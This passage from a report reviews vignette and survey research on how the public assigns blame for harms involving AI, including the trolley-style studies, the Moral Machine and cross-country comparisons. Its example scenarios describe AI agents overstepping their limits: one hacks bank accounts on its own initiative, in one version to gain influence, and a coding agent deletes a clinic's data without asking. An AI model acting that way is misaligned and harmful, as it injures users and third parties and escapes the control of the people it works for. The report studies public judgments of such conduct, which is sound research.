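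Comprehension checks catch respondents who have misread the case. Capraro and Vanzo asked which choice would earn the most money for each person, and excluded anyone who answered wrongly. Many studies instead use attention checks, which show only that people are reading, not that they understand the case. The queue-jumping survey, for example, told respondents to leave a question blank and write that they were paying attention. Most checks also wouldn't reveal that someone had read "200 people" as "at least 200".

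Exclusions also change who is left in the sample. Bigman and Gray dropped 647 people from their first study, about 22%, and the queue-jumping survey dropped 26%. Suppose 60% of the people who pass a check blame the developer, but 80% of those who fail would if they understood the case. If a fifth of the sample fails, the survey result will be 60%, when it would be 64% if everyone understood the case and was counted. A better check would explain the case again and give people another chance to answer.

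Researchers who preregister a study publish their hypotheses, exclusion rules and planned analyses before they collect data. Bigman and Gray preregistered their exclusion rules, which guards against the suspicion that they dropped people whose answers they disliked. If preregistration were common practice, fewer results would probably fall right at the threshold of significance. But preregistration can't improve a badly worded question, and a study that finds nothing may still go unpublished. It also doesn't establish whether two wordings state the same facts. To help check this, researchers could ask a separate group before the main study whether the two versions describe the same event.

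Of these remedies, only repeat sessions can distinguish people who are firmly on one side from people who keep changing sides. They are expensive, and many respondents don't come back. In the kidney studies, more than a third of the recruits answered too few questions to count, and those who stayed may have been more patient or more settled in their views. Respondents may also remember their earlier answers and repeat them. A longer gap between sessions reduces this problem but gives people more time to change their minds for good reasons, such as news that an agent has deleted another company's data. Researchers could ask returning respondents why their answers changed. Respondents who cite a fact they have learned should not count as unstable in the same way as those who don't notice the change.

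## Who is judged: the machine, its user or its developer?

Even when a survey's wording is well tested, the answers can depend on whom it asks respondents to judge, although the harm stays the same. Chen and Xie tested this in the mine-train experiment with 1,002 US adults, whom they recruited to resemble the population in sex, age and ethnicity. In every version, diverting the runaway train onto a side rail kills one miner and saves four.

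Each respondent read one of four versions. In three of them, a repairman, a repair robot, or a repair robot that the company's engineers had programmed was at the switch. In the fourth, the programmed robot was again at the switch, but respondents judged whether the engineers were allowed to program it to divert the train and whether they should.

| Whom respondents judged | Diverting the train is permissible | The train should go onto the side rail |
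| --- | --- | --- |
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot that engineers programmed | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers who program the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

Fewer people accepted diverting the train when the vignette mentioned engineers, but not every comparison is statistically significant. Researchers usually call a difference significant if its p-value is below 0.05, meaning a gap at least this large would appear less than 5% of the time if there were no real difference. On permissibility, the programmed robot scored significantly lower than the repairman (p = 0.027) and the plain robot (p = 0.029), while the engineers just missed significance against both (0.050 and 0.053). On what should happen, the programmed robot and the engineers both scored significantly lower than the plain robot (0.008 and 0.001), but neither scored significantly lower than the repairman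 (0.233 and 0.058). The plain robot scored 5.6 points higher than the repairman, but this difference could also be chance (0.143).

The results for the engineers and the programmed robot are almost the same, so the near misses are a poor reason to treat them differently. When the two versions that mention engineers are pooled and compared with the two that don't, the drop is about 9 percentage points on both questions, with 95% intervals from roughly 3 to 15. Chen and Xie did not preregister that comparison, so it calls for some caution. The effect is probably real, but a clear majority favoured diverting the train in every version.

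Of the 333 people who called diverting the train impermissible, 89 still said that it should happen. Chen and Xie suggest that in a tragic case people may feel bound to save the most lives and still regard the killing as forbidden. Some respondents may instead have taken "permissible" to mean legal. In either case, regulators should ask different questions when deciding whether to allow a design and when deciding whether to require it.

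### A framing effect or a relevant fact?

Programming a machine in advance is a different act from pulling a switch, so judging the engineers differently isn't a framing effect. The result for the programmed robot is harder to classify because its vignette adds only one sentence to the plain version. Readers of the plain version could have guessed that information, and if they did, the 9-point drop is a framing effect.

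Chen and Xie offer two explanations that are kinder to the respondents. People may object to turning a tragic exception into a standing rule, or to letting a machine make a life-and-death decision at all. But both objections apply equally to the plain robot, which is also a machine and presumably also follows a rule. Perhaps readers of the plain version imagined a robot that decided for itself. Chen and Xie didn't specify whether the engineers had written explicit rules or trained the robot on data, and people might judge a written rule more strictly.

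Respondents' written reasons give only mixed support to the idea that people object to delegating such decisions to robots. When a language model sorted the reasons by theme, objections to robots making these decisions appeared in 7.6% of answers about the plain robot, 12.4% about the programmed robot and 5.6% about the engineers. If delegation were the main worry, people judging the engineers should have raised it at least as often as the others, because the engineers were the ones delegating.

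If the added sentence taught people something, it should have had less effect on those who already knew how AI works. Chen and Xie asked respondents how much they knew about AI, how often they used it and how much formal training they had. They found no sign that the differences between versions depended on any of these (p = 0.699 for permissibility and 0.344 for what should happen), and concluded that AI literacy did not predict the answers either. This analysis was exploratory and not very sensitive. If half of the sample knew a lot about AI and half knew little, the study could measure the difference in the sentence's effect between the two groups only to within about 16 points, nearly twice the effect itself.

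A follow-up study could ask readers of the plain version whether anyone had programmed the robot. If nearly all of them said yes, the added sentence must have worked by drawing attention to something people already knew. Researchers could then show people both versions and ask whether the difference between them should matter.

A regulator writing a rule for developers doesn't need to wait for that result. Chen and Xie distinguish the norms for a human on the spot, a machine on the spot and the people who design the machine, and they argue that choosing which of these an AI system should follow is a moral decision, not a technical one. The choice seems fairly easy for a safety standard, because the standard governs what developers may build. The survey should therefore include developers in the story and ask about them.

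### Who gets the blame for a bank hack

Carro and Lagnado studied a crime, whereas in the train case nobody has done anything wrong before the emergency. In their basic vignette, the user, Henry Brown, asks the AI only to "generate money quickly", and it chooses to hack bank accounts. On average, respondents rated the AI's blame at 78 out of 100 and Henry's at 45. They also thought the AI was better able to foresee the outcome (68 against 38).

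Respondents blamed Henry much more when he ordered the hacking, but giving the AI more independence than in the basic vignette made almost no difference. In the most extreme version, Henry only mentions that he hopes to fund a political campaign, and the AI decides on its own that money would increase its influence. Respondents gave the AI 73 for blame and Henry 49, almost the same as when he had asked for money. A score of 49 seems odd for a man who asked for nothing. The standard deviation was 35, so respondents again disagreed widely.

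Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and Henry did the hacking.

| Instruction | Who gave it, and who hacked | Blame for the instructor | Blame for the hacker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hack the bank | Henry instructed the AI | 87 | 47 |
| Hack the bank | The AI instructed Henry | 57 | 87 |
| Make money | Henry instructed the AI | 50 | 74 |
| Make money | The AI instructed Henry | 26 | 94 |

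Respondents gave the human, Henry, 20 to 40 points more blame than the AI in the same role. When the instruction was to hack the bank, they blamed Henry more than the AI whether he gave the order or carried it out. When the instruction was only to make money, they put more blame on whoever chose to hack. Carro and Lagnado think people see an AI under orders as having little choice, but see a human given the same order as able to refuse.

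The original and swapped versions were tested in separate studies with separately recruited samples, so respondents were not randomly assigned to one version or the other. The gaps are probably too large to be explained by differences between the samples. A bigger worry is that some respondents may not have taken the swapped story seriously, because in it an AI wants money for its own political campaign.

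### Adding the developer

In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado added the AI's developer to the story. In one version, Henry orders the hacking. The developer had released the AI to beat competitors, even though its own security tests had shown that the AI could suggest attacks on banks. Respondents rated Henry's blame at 88, the developer's at 78 and the AI's at 49. In the other version, Henry only asks for money, and the developer never ran adequate tests. Respondents rated the developer's blame at 82, the AI's at 68 and Henry's at 36.

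Henry's rating of 36 is significantly lower than the 50 he got in the matching story without a developer (p = 0.044). The ratings for the AI didn't change significantly. Because the scales were separate, adding the developer didn't automatically lower Henry's rating. Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding another human to the chain mainly affects how people judge the humans already in it. But when Henry had ordered the crime, adding the developer didn't change how much he was blamed.

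The evidence that a careless developer reduces blame on an innocent user is weaker than the p-value suggests, because the two vignettes differ in other ways. The one without a developer mentions Henry's political campaign. The one with a developer omits the campaign and adds that he went grocery shopping while the AI worked, which should, if anything, increase his blame. The basic vignette is a closer match because it also omits the campaign. Henry's blame rating there was 45, about 9 points higher than in the developer vignette (95% interval roughly −4 to 21), so the difference could be due to chance.

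In another experiment, explaining how the AI works produced a larger drop in Henry's blame. Respondents read that AI agents usually consist of a language model, which plans, and a tool, which acts, and they rated the two parts separately. When Henry had asked only for money, his blame fell to 28, about 17 points lower than in the basic vignette (interval roughly 5 to 29), although his conduct was the same. A company's expert witness or a careful journalist could give such an explanation, and neither would expect it to reduce the user's blame.

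These results also bear on the deletion case, in which the developer either ignored its test results or never tested. Carro and Lagnado's respondents blamed the developer about equally for the two failings (78 and 82), although they thought the developer that had run the tests was better able to foresee the harm (81 against 62). People may consider failing to test as bad as ignoring the results, but the experiment doesn't isolate the two failings. The user was guilty in the story where the developer ignored its tests and innocent in the other, and a guilty user may draw blame away from the developer. A proper test would keep the user's request the same in both stories.

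### Do people blame machines more than humans?

Carro and Lagnado found that people blamed a human hacker more than an AI hacker, but several other experiments suggest the opposite. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021), 515 people across two studies read stories about crashes. Each person read only about crashes that were a human driver's fault or only about crashes that were an automated car's fault. People blamed the automated car more than the human driver for the same mistakes.

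People blamed both automated cars and human drivers less in difficult situations. In the second study by Franklin and colleagues, however, they blamed the car more than the human driver in both complex and unfamiliar situations, while the result for simple situations was inconclusive. The researchers had reason to expect people to excuse each kind of driver for the mistakes that are hard for it to avoid. Automated cars react quickly but struggle with unfamiliar situations, such as having to cross the central line illegally to get past a stationary vehicle.

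The difference between car and human was small, and the situation mattered much more. Average blame in the second study fell from about 73 out of 100 in simple situations to 61 in unfamiliar ones and 47 in complex ones. Respondents judged the car more harshly even though they thought it was more likely than a human to make a mistake, so disappointed expectations don't seem to explain the difference. Franklin and colleagues tentatively suggest that people hold machines to a higher standard of driving.

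*Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) also found more blame for machines. It asked 195 undergraduates about a runaway trolley, with either a railway worker or an AI program at the switch. The average blame rating was 44 for the AI and 32 for the worker, whether or not they diverted the trolley. But ratings of how permissible or wrong the behaviour was did not differ significantly. Chen and Xie likewise found no difference in permissibility between their repairman and their robot. In these dilemmas, people seem to apply much the same rule to humans and machines but blame the machine more.

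The extra blame depends on the case. Zhang and colleagues found that when the choice was whether to push someone off a footbridge to stop the trolley, people's judgments depended on whether the agent pushed, not on whether it was a human or an AI.

Research by Bertram Malle and colleagues narrows the difference further. Zhang and colleagues report that in Malle's 2015 experiment, people thought sacrificing one person to save four was more permissible for a robot than for a human. People also blamed a human much more for making the sacrifice than for refusing, but blamed a robot almost equally for both. By 2025 Malle's group had run thirteen studies and, according to Chen and Xie, found that people hold humans and robots to similar norms in such dilemmas. The remaining difference was that people blamed a human less than a robot for doing nothing. This looks more like sympathy for a person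 who can't bring himself to kill than general hostility to machines.

### Why a human teammate gets more responsibility

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result from four studies of bank lending, with 1,801 people in total. Respondents read about an employee who processes loans with either a colleague or an AI system. An audit finds that the team made a serious mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, but the story doesn't reveal which member caused it. Respondents then used a slider to divide responsibility between the two.

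When the mistake was a minor filing error, respondents gave the employee 65 out of 100 points with an AI teammate and 54 with a human one. The gap was similar for serious errors. It also appeared when respondents imagined being the employee, although they could have protected themselves by blaming the machine. In one such study, they gave themselves 56 points with an AI teammate and 45 with a human one.

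With an AI on the team, people gave the human more responsibility on average, but they also disagreed more about how much. In the filing-error case, the standard deviation was 23, compared with 15 when both teammates were human. Answers about two humans clustered around an even split, which is what the story justifies.

Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to autonomy. Respondents thought the employee acted more freely than the AI, and these ratings statistically accounted for about 5 of the 12 points by which the AI teammate raised the employee's responsibility in that study. However, respondents rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, so some may have been justifying an answer they had already given. The researchers also did not preregister any of the studies. A stronger test would vary autonomy directly, for example by telling half the respondents that the employee could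 not overrule the AI.

| Study | Case | Who could get the blame | Result for the machine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Franklin and colleagues | Driving mistakes | The driver | More than a human driver |
| Zhang and colleagues | Trolley dilemma | The person or AI at the switch | More than a human worker |
| Nyilasy and colleagues | Loan error by a team | Two teammates, from a fixed total | Less than a human teammate |
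| Carro and Lagnado | Bank hack | User and AI, on separate scales | Less than a human in the same role |

In these studies, respondents judged machines more harshly than humans when they judged the machine alone, and less harshly when they also judged a human who had been involved. One explanation is that respondents who judge a machine alone blame it for its manufacturer's faults too. A respondent who thinks the carmaker sold an unsafe car can express this only by blaming the car. Franklin and colleagues thought shared responsibility was an unlikely explanation, because sharing blame with developers should reduce the car's share. But that assumes respondents had set some blame aside for the developers, and they had no way to record it in the survey.

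The slider alone doesn't explain the loan results. If respondents had only thought that a machine deserved a fifth more blame than a human for the same mistake, they would have given the employee about 45 of the 100 points, but they gave 65. It seems more likely that they saw the employee as a supervisor who should have checked the AI's work, a role that nobody has when a car drives itself. The bank hack also differs from the crashes because it was a deliberate crime rather than an accident, and people may judge humans who choose to do wrong even more harshly than machines that fail at a task.

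Carro and Lagnado cite an apparent exception to this pattern, a study set in agriculture in which people blamed a robot less than they blamed a human or a corporation for the same decision. To separate the explanations, researchers would have to keep the accident the same and vary three things independently: whether a human or an AI made the mistake, whether the survey also asks about a supervisor and a manufacturer, and whether respondents divide a fixed total of blame or rate each party separately.

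### Seeing a mind in an AI

How a vignette describes the AI may matter as much as which parties it includes. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, asked 180 people about incidents based on real ones, including one in which a photo service labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas. Respondents rated how far the AI could plan, make intentional decisions, feel emotions and so on. They also divided responsibility, on average giving the programmer 40%, the company 35%, the government 17% and the AI 8%.

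People who saw more of a mind in the AI held it more responsible. Each extra point on the seven-point scale of perceived mind was associated with a share of responsibility about 4 percentage points higher for the AI and 3 points lower for the company, while the shares of the programmer and the government did not fall significantly. This is a correlation, so people who wanted to blame the AI may have credited it with a mind to make sense of their answer. The shares had to add up to 100%, so any increase for the AI had to come from another party, but it came mainly from the company, which has the most to gain if the public blames the product itself.

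Joo then ran two experiments that varied how much an AI seemed to have a mind. In the first, some respondents read about an AI that decided who would get Covid vaccines, and others read that the AI was called Tay, a tall 30-year-old man who enjoyed hiking and had a dog. This time, respondents rated each party separately. Joo concludes from the experiments that seeing a mind in an AI makes people blame it more, but presents a shift of blame away from the company only as a possibility that the research explored.

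The description of Tay is a crude way to make an AI seem to have a mind, because it also adds a name, a sex and a life story, and it is false of any real AI. Nyilasy and colleagues measured the impression of a mind without trying to change it, and got a different result. Their respondents saw much less of a mind in an AI teammate than in a human one, but these ratings did not predict how they divided responsibility. The difference between the studies may again depend on who else is in the scenario. A human teammate is an obvious person to hold responsible however clever the AI seems, whereas the programmers and companies in Joo's study are more distant.

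A regulator can avoid most of this problem by describing the agent in the deletion case without a name or feelings. Verbs such as "decided" or "wanted" could also suggest a mind, and Carro and Lagnado's vignettes use several of them. Removing every such verb would make it hard to explain what the agent did, so researchers should probably test a few descriptions and report whether the answers differ.

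### What to settle before asking anyone

Suppose a regulator is considering a rule that coding agents must ask before deleting data, and commissions a survey with the question "Who is responsible for the loss of the clinic's records?" The answers could support very different conclusions about the rule. In the experiments above, respondents' judgments of the AI ranged from 8% of the responsibility, when they could also choose a programmer, a company and a government, to 78 out of 100 for blame, when the only other party was a user who had asked for money. The cases differed, but the list of parties probably explains some of the gap.

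The regulator should first decide whom the rule will bind. A rule about confirmation steps binds developers, so the survey has to ask about developers, even if respondents would more naturally talk about the agent or the software company that ran it. A rule about supervising agents would need a different survey because it would bind deployers.

The relevant judgment about a confirmation step is whether developers should add one for every customer, not who is to blame for a past loss.

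The vignette then has to state whether the software company could have stopped the agent, whether anyone was supposed to be watching it, and what the developer knew, because respondents would otherwise guess. Respondents who assume that a human was supervising will probably expect less of the developer than those who assume that nobody was. If the survey asks about fault, the regulator must also choose between separate ratings and a fixed total. Separate ratings are better for finding out whether people think the developer is at fault at all, and a fixed total makes sense only if somebody will have to divide the loss.

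For the confirmation rule, the survey question could therefore be: "A company is about to release a coding agent to all its customers. Its engineers have programmed the agent to delete data without asking. They expect it to destroy the wrong data 50 times a year. If the agent asked first, this would happen 5 times a year, but it would interrupt customers 200,000 times, for 30 seconds each. Should the company make the agent ask first?" This is less vivid than a story about a clinic that has lost its records, and it doesn't mention blame. A court dividing compensation after such a loss would need a separate survey, in which respondents are told who is able to pay and what happens to any share of the fault they assign to the AI.

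## How widely are the judgments shared across countries and groups?

A regulator who relies on public judgments only where people agree needs to know how widely they agree. People might agree within a country but not across countries, or a national average might hide a split between groups. The largest set of answers comes from the Moral Machine, a website where 2.3 million visitors from 233 countries and territories made 39.61 million decisions about driverless cars between June 2016 and December 2017. The site was available in ten languages.

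### How the Moral Machine measured preferences

Each dilemma showed a driverless car with failed brakes. The car would kill one group of characters if it stayed on course and another if it swerved, and visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred. Software chose one to five characters for each group from a set of 20, including a baby, an executive, a homeless person and a dog.

A session had 13 dilemmas. Twelve tested six preferences, with two dilemmas for each: humans over pets, more lives over fewer, young over old, women over men, fit over unfit, and high status over low. The remaining dilemma was completely random. The software also randomly varied which group would die if the car did nothing, whether the car endangered its passengers or only pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. About 26 million different dilemmas were possible.

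The Moral Machine is a conjoint study, so its main results are the average effects of single features. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. According to *The Moral Machine experiment*, visitors spared the young 49 percentage points more often than the elderly. Because one group had to die in each dilemma, this implies that visitors spared the young about 74.5% of the time and the elderly about 25.5%. The preference for staying on course was only 6 points, or 53% to 47%.

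The researchers compared passengers only with pedestrians at crossings without signals. Passengers can't jaywalk, so comparing them with all pedestrians, including jaywalkers, would have mixed any preference between passengers and pedestrians with any preference between people who cross legally and people who don't.

The size of an effect also depends on which groups the dilemmas set against each other. The main results include only dilemmas that contrast the groups, such as women against men. The supplement to *The Moral Machine experiment* explains that adding an equal number of dilemmas with similar groups on both sides would halve five of the nine effects, including age. The 49 points therefore measure how much age affects people's choices when a car must kill either young or old people, not across all the accidents a car might have.

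### Volunteers and representative samples

Only 27% of the volunteers who gave their details were women, and most were college-educated. But among the 492,921 who completed a survey about their age, sex, income, education, politics and religion, none of these characteristics reversed a preference. For example, men also preferred to spare women, though less strongly than women did.

Researchers can partly correct an unbalanced sample by giving more weight to the answers of underrepresented groups. If 60% of men and 80% of women support a rule, a sample with 27% women will show about 65% support, and weighting the sexes equally will raise this to 70%. "The Moral Machine Experiment" reweighted its American data by sex, age, income and education. The direction and ranking of the effects stayed the same, except for the weak preference between passengers and pedestrians. Reweighting works only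 if the women who visited the site think like the women who didn't, however, and it can't correct for an interest in driverless cars shared by visitors of both sexes.

Bigman and Gray's first study is a better check because its samples were closer to the American and British populations. When participants had only two options, nearly all chose to spare children over elderly people, a much larger majority than in the Moral Machine. One likely reason is that Bigman and Gray asked only about age, whereas a Moral Machine visitor might spare an older group because it was crossing legally. The check covers only two Western countries, and it doesn't settle the dispute about people who would prefer equal treatment if they could ask for it.

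### Three groups of countries

"The Moral Machine Experiment" compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents. It calculated all nine effects for each country and converted them into standard scores, which measure how many standard deviations a country is above or below the average country. It then grouped countries with similar scores.

The countries fell into three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster contains Latin America, France and some countries with French influence. The same clusters appeared among visitors who saw the pictures without opening the written descriptions, so translation differences probably didn't cause them.

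The preferences for sparing young people and for sparing high-status people were much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. The Southern cluster also had a weaker preference for humans over pets and unusually strong preferences for women and fit people. Only the preferences for pedestrians over passengers and for people crossing legally were about equally strong in all three clusters.

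These clusters can make countries look more opposed than they are. If the preference for saving more lives were 55 points in one country and 40 in another, and the standard deviation across countries were 5 points, the two countries would be three standard deviations apart, which is a huge gap in standard scores. But people in the first would save the larger group 77.5% of the time and people in the second 70% of the time, so a rule favouring the larger group would have clear majority support in both. Answers to the classic trolley dilemmas show a similar pattern across 42 countries. The order in which people rank the cases is shared, but the number who accept each sacrifice differs widely between countries.

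Some differences between countries may also reflect different circumstances rather than different values. People in poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of jaywalkers. *The Moral Machine experiment* suggests that they are used to seeing rules broken without punishment. If a town has few working crossings, a person who crosses illegally may not be careless, and a visitor from a country with good crossings might agree after learning about the lack of crossings. A researcher could test this by stating in the vignette how far away the nearest crossing is.

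The estimates are also imprecise for countries with small samples, the smallest of which had 101 people. If each person completed one session, they made about 200 choices about age in total, which gives a 95% interval of at least 12 points either side of the estimate. For the whole dataset, the interval is less than 0.2 points either side. Countries culturally closer to the United States tended to answer more like it, with a rank correlation of 0.49. This is good evidence that the differences between countries aren't just noise, but it doesn't show that a country's volunteers represent its population.

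### Blame for a careless user in four countries

Driverless-car dilemmas test judgments about who should die rather than who is to blame. In *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) asked people in the United States, Britain, China and Singapore about blame. Their 1,802 respondents matched each country's population in age and sex.

Each respondent read one of six versions of a story about Robin, who skims a blog post and publishes it. Robin either wrote the post without AI, generated it with a standard language model, or generated it with one trained further on Robin's earlier writing. The post contained either useful information or harmful disinformation. Respondents rated how much credit or blame Robin deserved, from 0 to 100. For the harmful post, average blame differed as follows.

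| Country | Standard model compared with no AI | Personalised model compared with no AI | Personalised model compared with standard model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Britain | +11.4 | +13.2 | +1.8 |
| United States | +5.5 | +2.7 | −2.7 |
| China | −3.1 | +2.2 | +5.3 |
| Singapore | No data | No data | +3.7 |

The researchers had predicted that the type of model would make little difference to blame, and they found no significant difference in Britain, the United States or Singapore. In China, respondents blamed Robin more for using the personalised model (p = 0.045), but the difference was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for experience with language models and attitudes to technology (p = 0.096). The Chinese result is also close to Singapore's, so it is poor evidence of a distinctive Chinese view.

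British respondents blamed Robin significantly more for using either kind of model than for writing the post without AI, while American and Chinese respondents did not. A significant result in one country but not in another doesn't establish that the countries differ, so the effects need a direct comparison. For the standard model, the British effect is about 6 points larger than the American one (95% interval roughly −2 to 14) and about 14 points larger than the Chinese one (roughly 8 to 21). Britain therefore probably differs from China, but for the standard model it may not differ from the United States.

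The way Earp and colleagues collected the answers could explain part of this. They used one online platform in Britain and the United States, another in China and a third in Singapore. They also excluded 30% of the British respondents but only 10% of the Chinese ones, mostly for failing comprehension checks. In Singapore, a programming error spoiled the versions without AI. They had not planned the comparisons between countries and present them as exploratory.

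Respondents within each country agreed fairly closely about how much to blame Robin. The published effect sizes imply a standard deviation of about 15 to 20 points in each country, compared with 35 for Henry in the bank-hack case when he had asked only for money. This may be because Robin's carelessness is obvious in every version. Several respondents commented that people should check their work before publishing it, however they produced it. But the survey covered only Robin, so it can't show whether people in these countries would agree about how much to blame the company that built the model.

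### A hundred uses of AI

Eriksson and colleagues covered far more cases, but only in the United States. They selected 100 uses of AI and had each of 589 respondents rate 12 of them, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). Average ratings ranged from 1.31, for letting AI decide about launching nuclear weapons, to 6.01, for thanking an AI assistant and treating it courteously.

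The five qualities on their checklist were risk, benefit, dishonesty, unnaturalness and reduced accountability. To test how well these qualities predict acceptance, the researchers fitted a model to 99 of the 100 uses, predicted the average rating of the remaining one, and repeated this for every use. The predictions explained 91.4% of the variation in average ratings, compared with 69.6% for a model with only risk and benefit.

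Respondents always ticked the qualities before rating acceptability, so some may have adjusted one answer to fit the other. To reduce this problem, Eriksson and colleagues measured each quality by averaging the views of people who accepted a use and people who rejected it. The model then explained 46.6% of the variation. The two sides largely agreed about which uses were risky (a correlation of 0.69) and which reduced accountability (0.66), but agreed only weakly about which were beneficial (0.20). Some of their disagreement may therefore be about what AI can do for people, and better evidence could help settle that part.

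Individuals can disagree even when average ratings are predictable. Only 36.7% of the variation in individual ratings came from consistent differences between the uses. The rest came from sources such as some people being more favourable to AI in general. Treated as a correlation between two people's ratings, this figure is about 0.37. But about 70 people rated each use, and averaging that many ratings removes most of the individual variation. A second sample of the same size would probably produce averages that correlate at about 0.98 with the first. A regulator could therefore forecast the public's average reaction quite well without being able to predict any particular person's.

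### What an average can hide

Suppose 100 people use the same seven-point scale to rate the release of a coding agent that deletes data without asking. Here are two invented sets of answers.

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Average | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People in the first population | 0 | 5 | 20 | 50 | 20 | 5 | 0 | 4.0 | 0.9 |
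| People in the second population | 40 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 40 | 4.0 | 2.8 |

Both populations have an exactly neutral average. In the first, half the people have no view either way and hardly anyone feels strongly, so most would probably tolerate either a permissive or a strict rule. In the second, nobody is neutral, and either rule would anger about half the people. Describing the public as neutral would therefore be badly wrong for the second population, though roughly true of the first.

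Changes in averages are ambiguous too. If a warning label raises the average in the second population from 4.0 to 4.6, ten people may have switched from 1 to 7 while everyone else's answers stayed the same, or most people may have become slightly more favourable. The Moral Machine's effects are ambiguous in the same way. Visitors could have spared the young 74.5% of the time because about three-quarters of them always did so, or because most of them did so in about three out of four dilemmas.

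*Diverse Perspectives on AI* (Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example of a divided public. The researchers asked 197 people in an online survey whether someone should develop various AI systems, and coded yes as 1 and no as −1. The average for an AI lawyer was 0.04. Respondents could only answer yes or no, so about 52% said yes and 48% said no. When the researchers multiplied each answer by the respondent's confidence, from 1 to 5, the standard deviation was 4.0. With an average close to zero, this is possible only if many people on both sides were quite confident rather than indifferent.

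People agreed much more about some other systems. About 83% supported an AI that provides IT support, compared with 38% for an AI elementary-school teacher. About 100 people judged each use, so each figure has a margin of error of 10 points or less. In a statistical model that adjusted for other characteristics, support for AI in professional roles was about 24 percentage points lower among women and other non-male respondents than among men. Whether a national sample shows majority support could therefore depend on how many women it contains.

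Mun and colleagues also asked what would change respondents' minds. Just over half of the answers mentioned how well the system works, and 42.3% mentioned its effects on society, such as lost jobs. Stating the system's error rate in a vignette might therefore reduce some of the disagreement between the two sides. It would be less likely to sway people who object to replacing teachers however good the software is.

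An average near the end of a scale rules out two large opposing camps. In the survey of 100 uses, forcing an AI system to perform tasks beyond its safety parameters had an average rating of 1.61. The lowest possible rating was 1, so higher ratings added only 0.61 to the average. Anyone who found this use acceptable chose 5 or more, at least 4 points above the minimum, so they can have made up at most 15% of respondents (0.61 / 4). For decisions about nuclear weapons, the limit is 8%. But the average for a company analysing an AI employee's internal decision-making without telling it was 4.12, which could reflect either two large camps or broad agreement near the middle.

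### Who is missing from the surveys

Most recent surveys recruit from online panels of paid respondents. A sample described as representative usually matches the population on a few characteristics. Earp and colleagues matched age and sex, and Eriksson and colleagues also matched political affiliation. Such a sample can still contain too many people who are comfortable with computers. This matters for questions about AI because respondents with more experience of AI rated its uses as more acceptable.

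These studies include nobody without internet access, and they leave out many countries. The four-country experiment included nobody in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. The Moral Machine had respondents in 233 countries and territories, but about 100 of these had too few for the country analysis. Its volunteers may also have been less typical of the population in poorer countries than in richer ones, because fewer people in poorer countries could get online. If so, the Moral Machine may have understated the differences between countries.

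Some answers in newer surveys may come from language models rather than people. *SimBench* (2025), which tests how well language models simulate human behaviour, includes dilemmas from the Moral Machine and instructs the model to answer as a user of the website. A paid respondent could have a model answer a vignette survey in a similar way. The Moral Machine finished collecting data long before this was practical, but newer studies can't assume that a fluent answer came from a person.

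Attention checks provide little protection against machine-generated answers, because a current language model can easily follow the instructions. Stricter checks could make the problem worse. If 600 people and 60 machines answer a survey, and a difficult comprehension check removes a quarter of the people but none of the machines, the machines' share of the answers rises from 9% to 12%. Eriksson and colleagues excluded only 11 of their 600 recruits for failing attention checks, answering too quickly or looking like bots. That could mean few machines took part or few were caught.

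Machine-written answers pull survey results towards the model's usual answer, whereas random noise in people's answers pulls them towards an even split. Suppose 50% of people in one country and 70% in another blame the developer. If a fifth of the answers in both countries come from a model that selects the developer 90% of the time, the survey results will be 58% and 74%. Blame looks more common in both countries, and the gap shrinks from 20 points to 16. A regulator looking for judgments that countries share could mistake this effect of the model for human agreement. Interviewing part of each sample in person would help to detect the problem and would also reach people who are offline, but it costs much more than an online panel.

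### Agreement on direction and agreement on amount

The evidence for wide agreement is strongest on the direction of people's judgments. In the Moral Machine, the preferences for saving more lives and for saving humans over animals were among the strongest, and countries differed mainly in how strong these preferences were. In all four countries that Earp and colleagues studied, people blamed Robin for carelessly publishing disinformation, whichever tool Robin had used. Americans overwhelmingly reject a few extreme uses of AI, but surveys in other countries would be needed to show whether people there do too.

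Evidence of agreement is much weaker on how much age, sex or status should count, and on whether AI should do a lawyer's or a teacher's job. These surveys also do not establish that people agree on what a developer owes the public, because none included questions about how much testing or risk people would accept.

That gap matters because a safety standard usually has to state an amount. At least 85% of Eriksson and colleagues' respondents did not call it acceptable to push an AI system beyond its safety parameters, but that question didn't cover what the parameters should be. People who agree that a coding agent must stay within its limits may still disagree about whether those limits should let it delete a customer's data without asking.

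## Do AI practitioners judge as the public does?

For now, the people who build a coding agent largely decide what it may delete. A regulator could safely leave many of these decisions to them if they judge harms as the public does. Otherwise, the regulator needs to know where the two groups disagree and why.

A brief search found no published experiment that directly compares AI practitioners with the public by giving both groups the same vignettes about harm caused by AI. The nearest evidence comes from a vignette experiment on software engineers, several surveys of both groups about values and policies, and interviews with people who build AI for health care. None of these compares how the two groups assign blame.

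### Software engineers and a code of ethics

The vignette experiment, *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018), is about software development rather than AI. It presented 11 cases to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional software engineers in the United States. One case resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software made diesel cars run more cleanly during inspections. Respondents imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. For each case, they chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

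About half of the respondents read that the company's culture was based on the code of ethics of the ACM, a professional association for computing, and saw a short version of the code. The others read only that the company had strong ethical standards. Seeing the code did not significantly change the answers of students or professionals in any of the cases.

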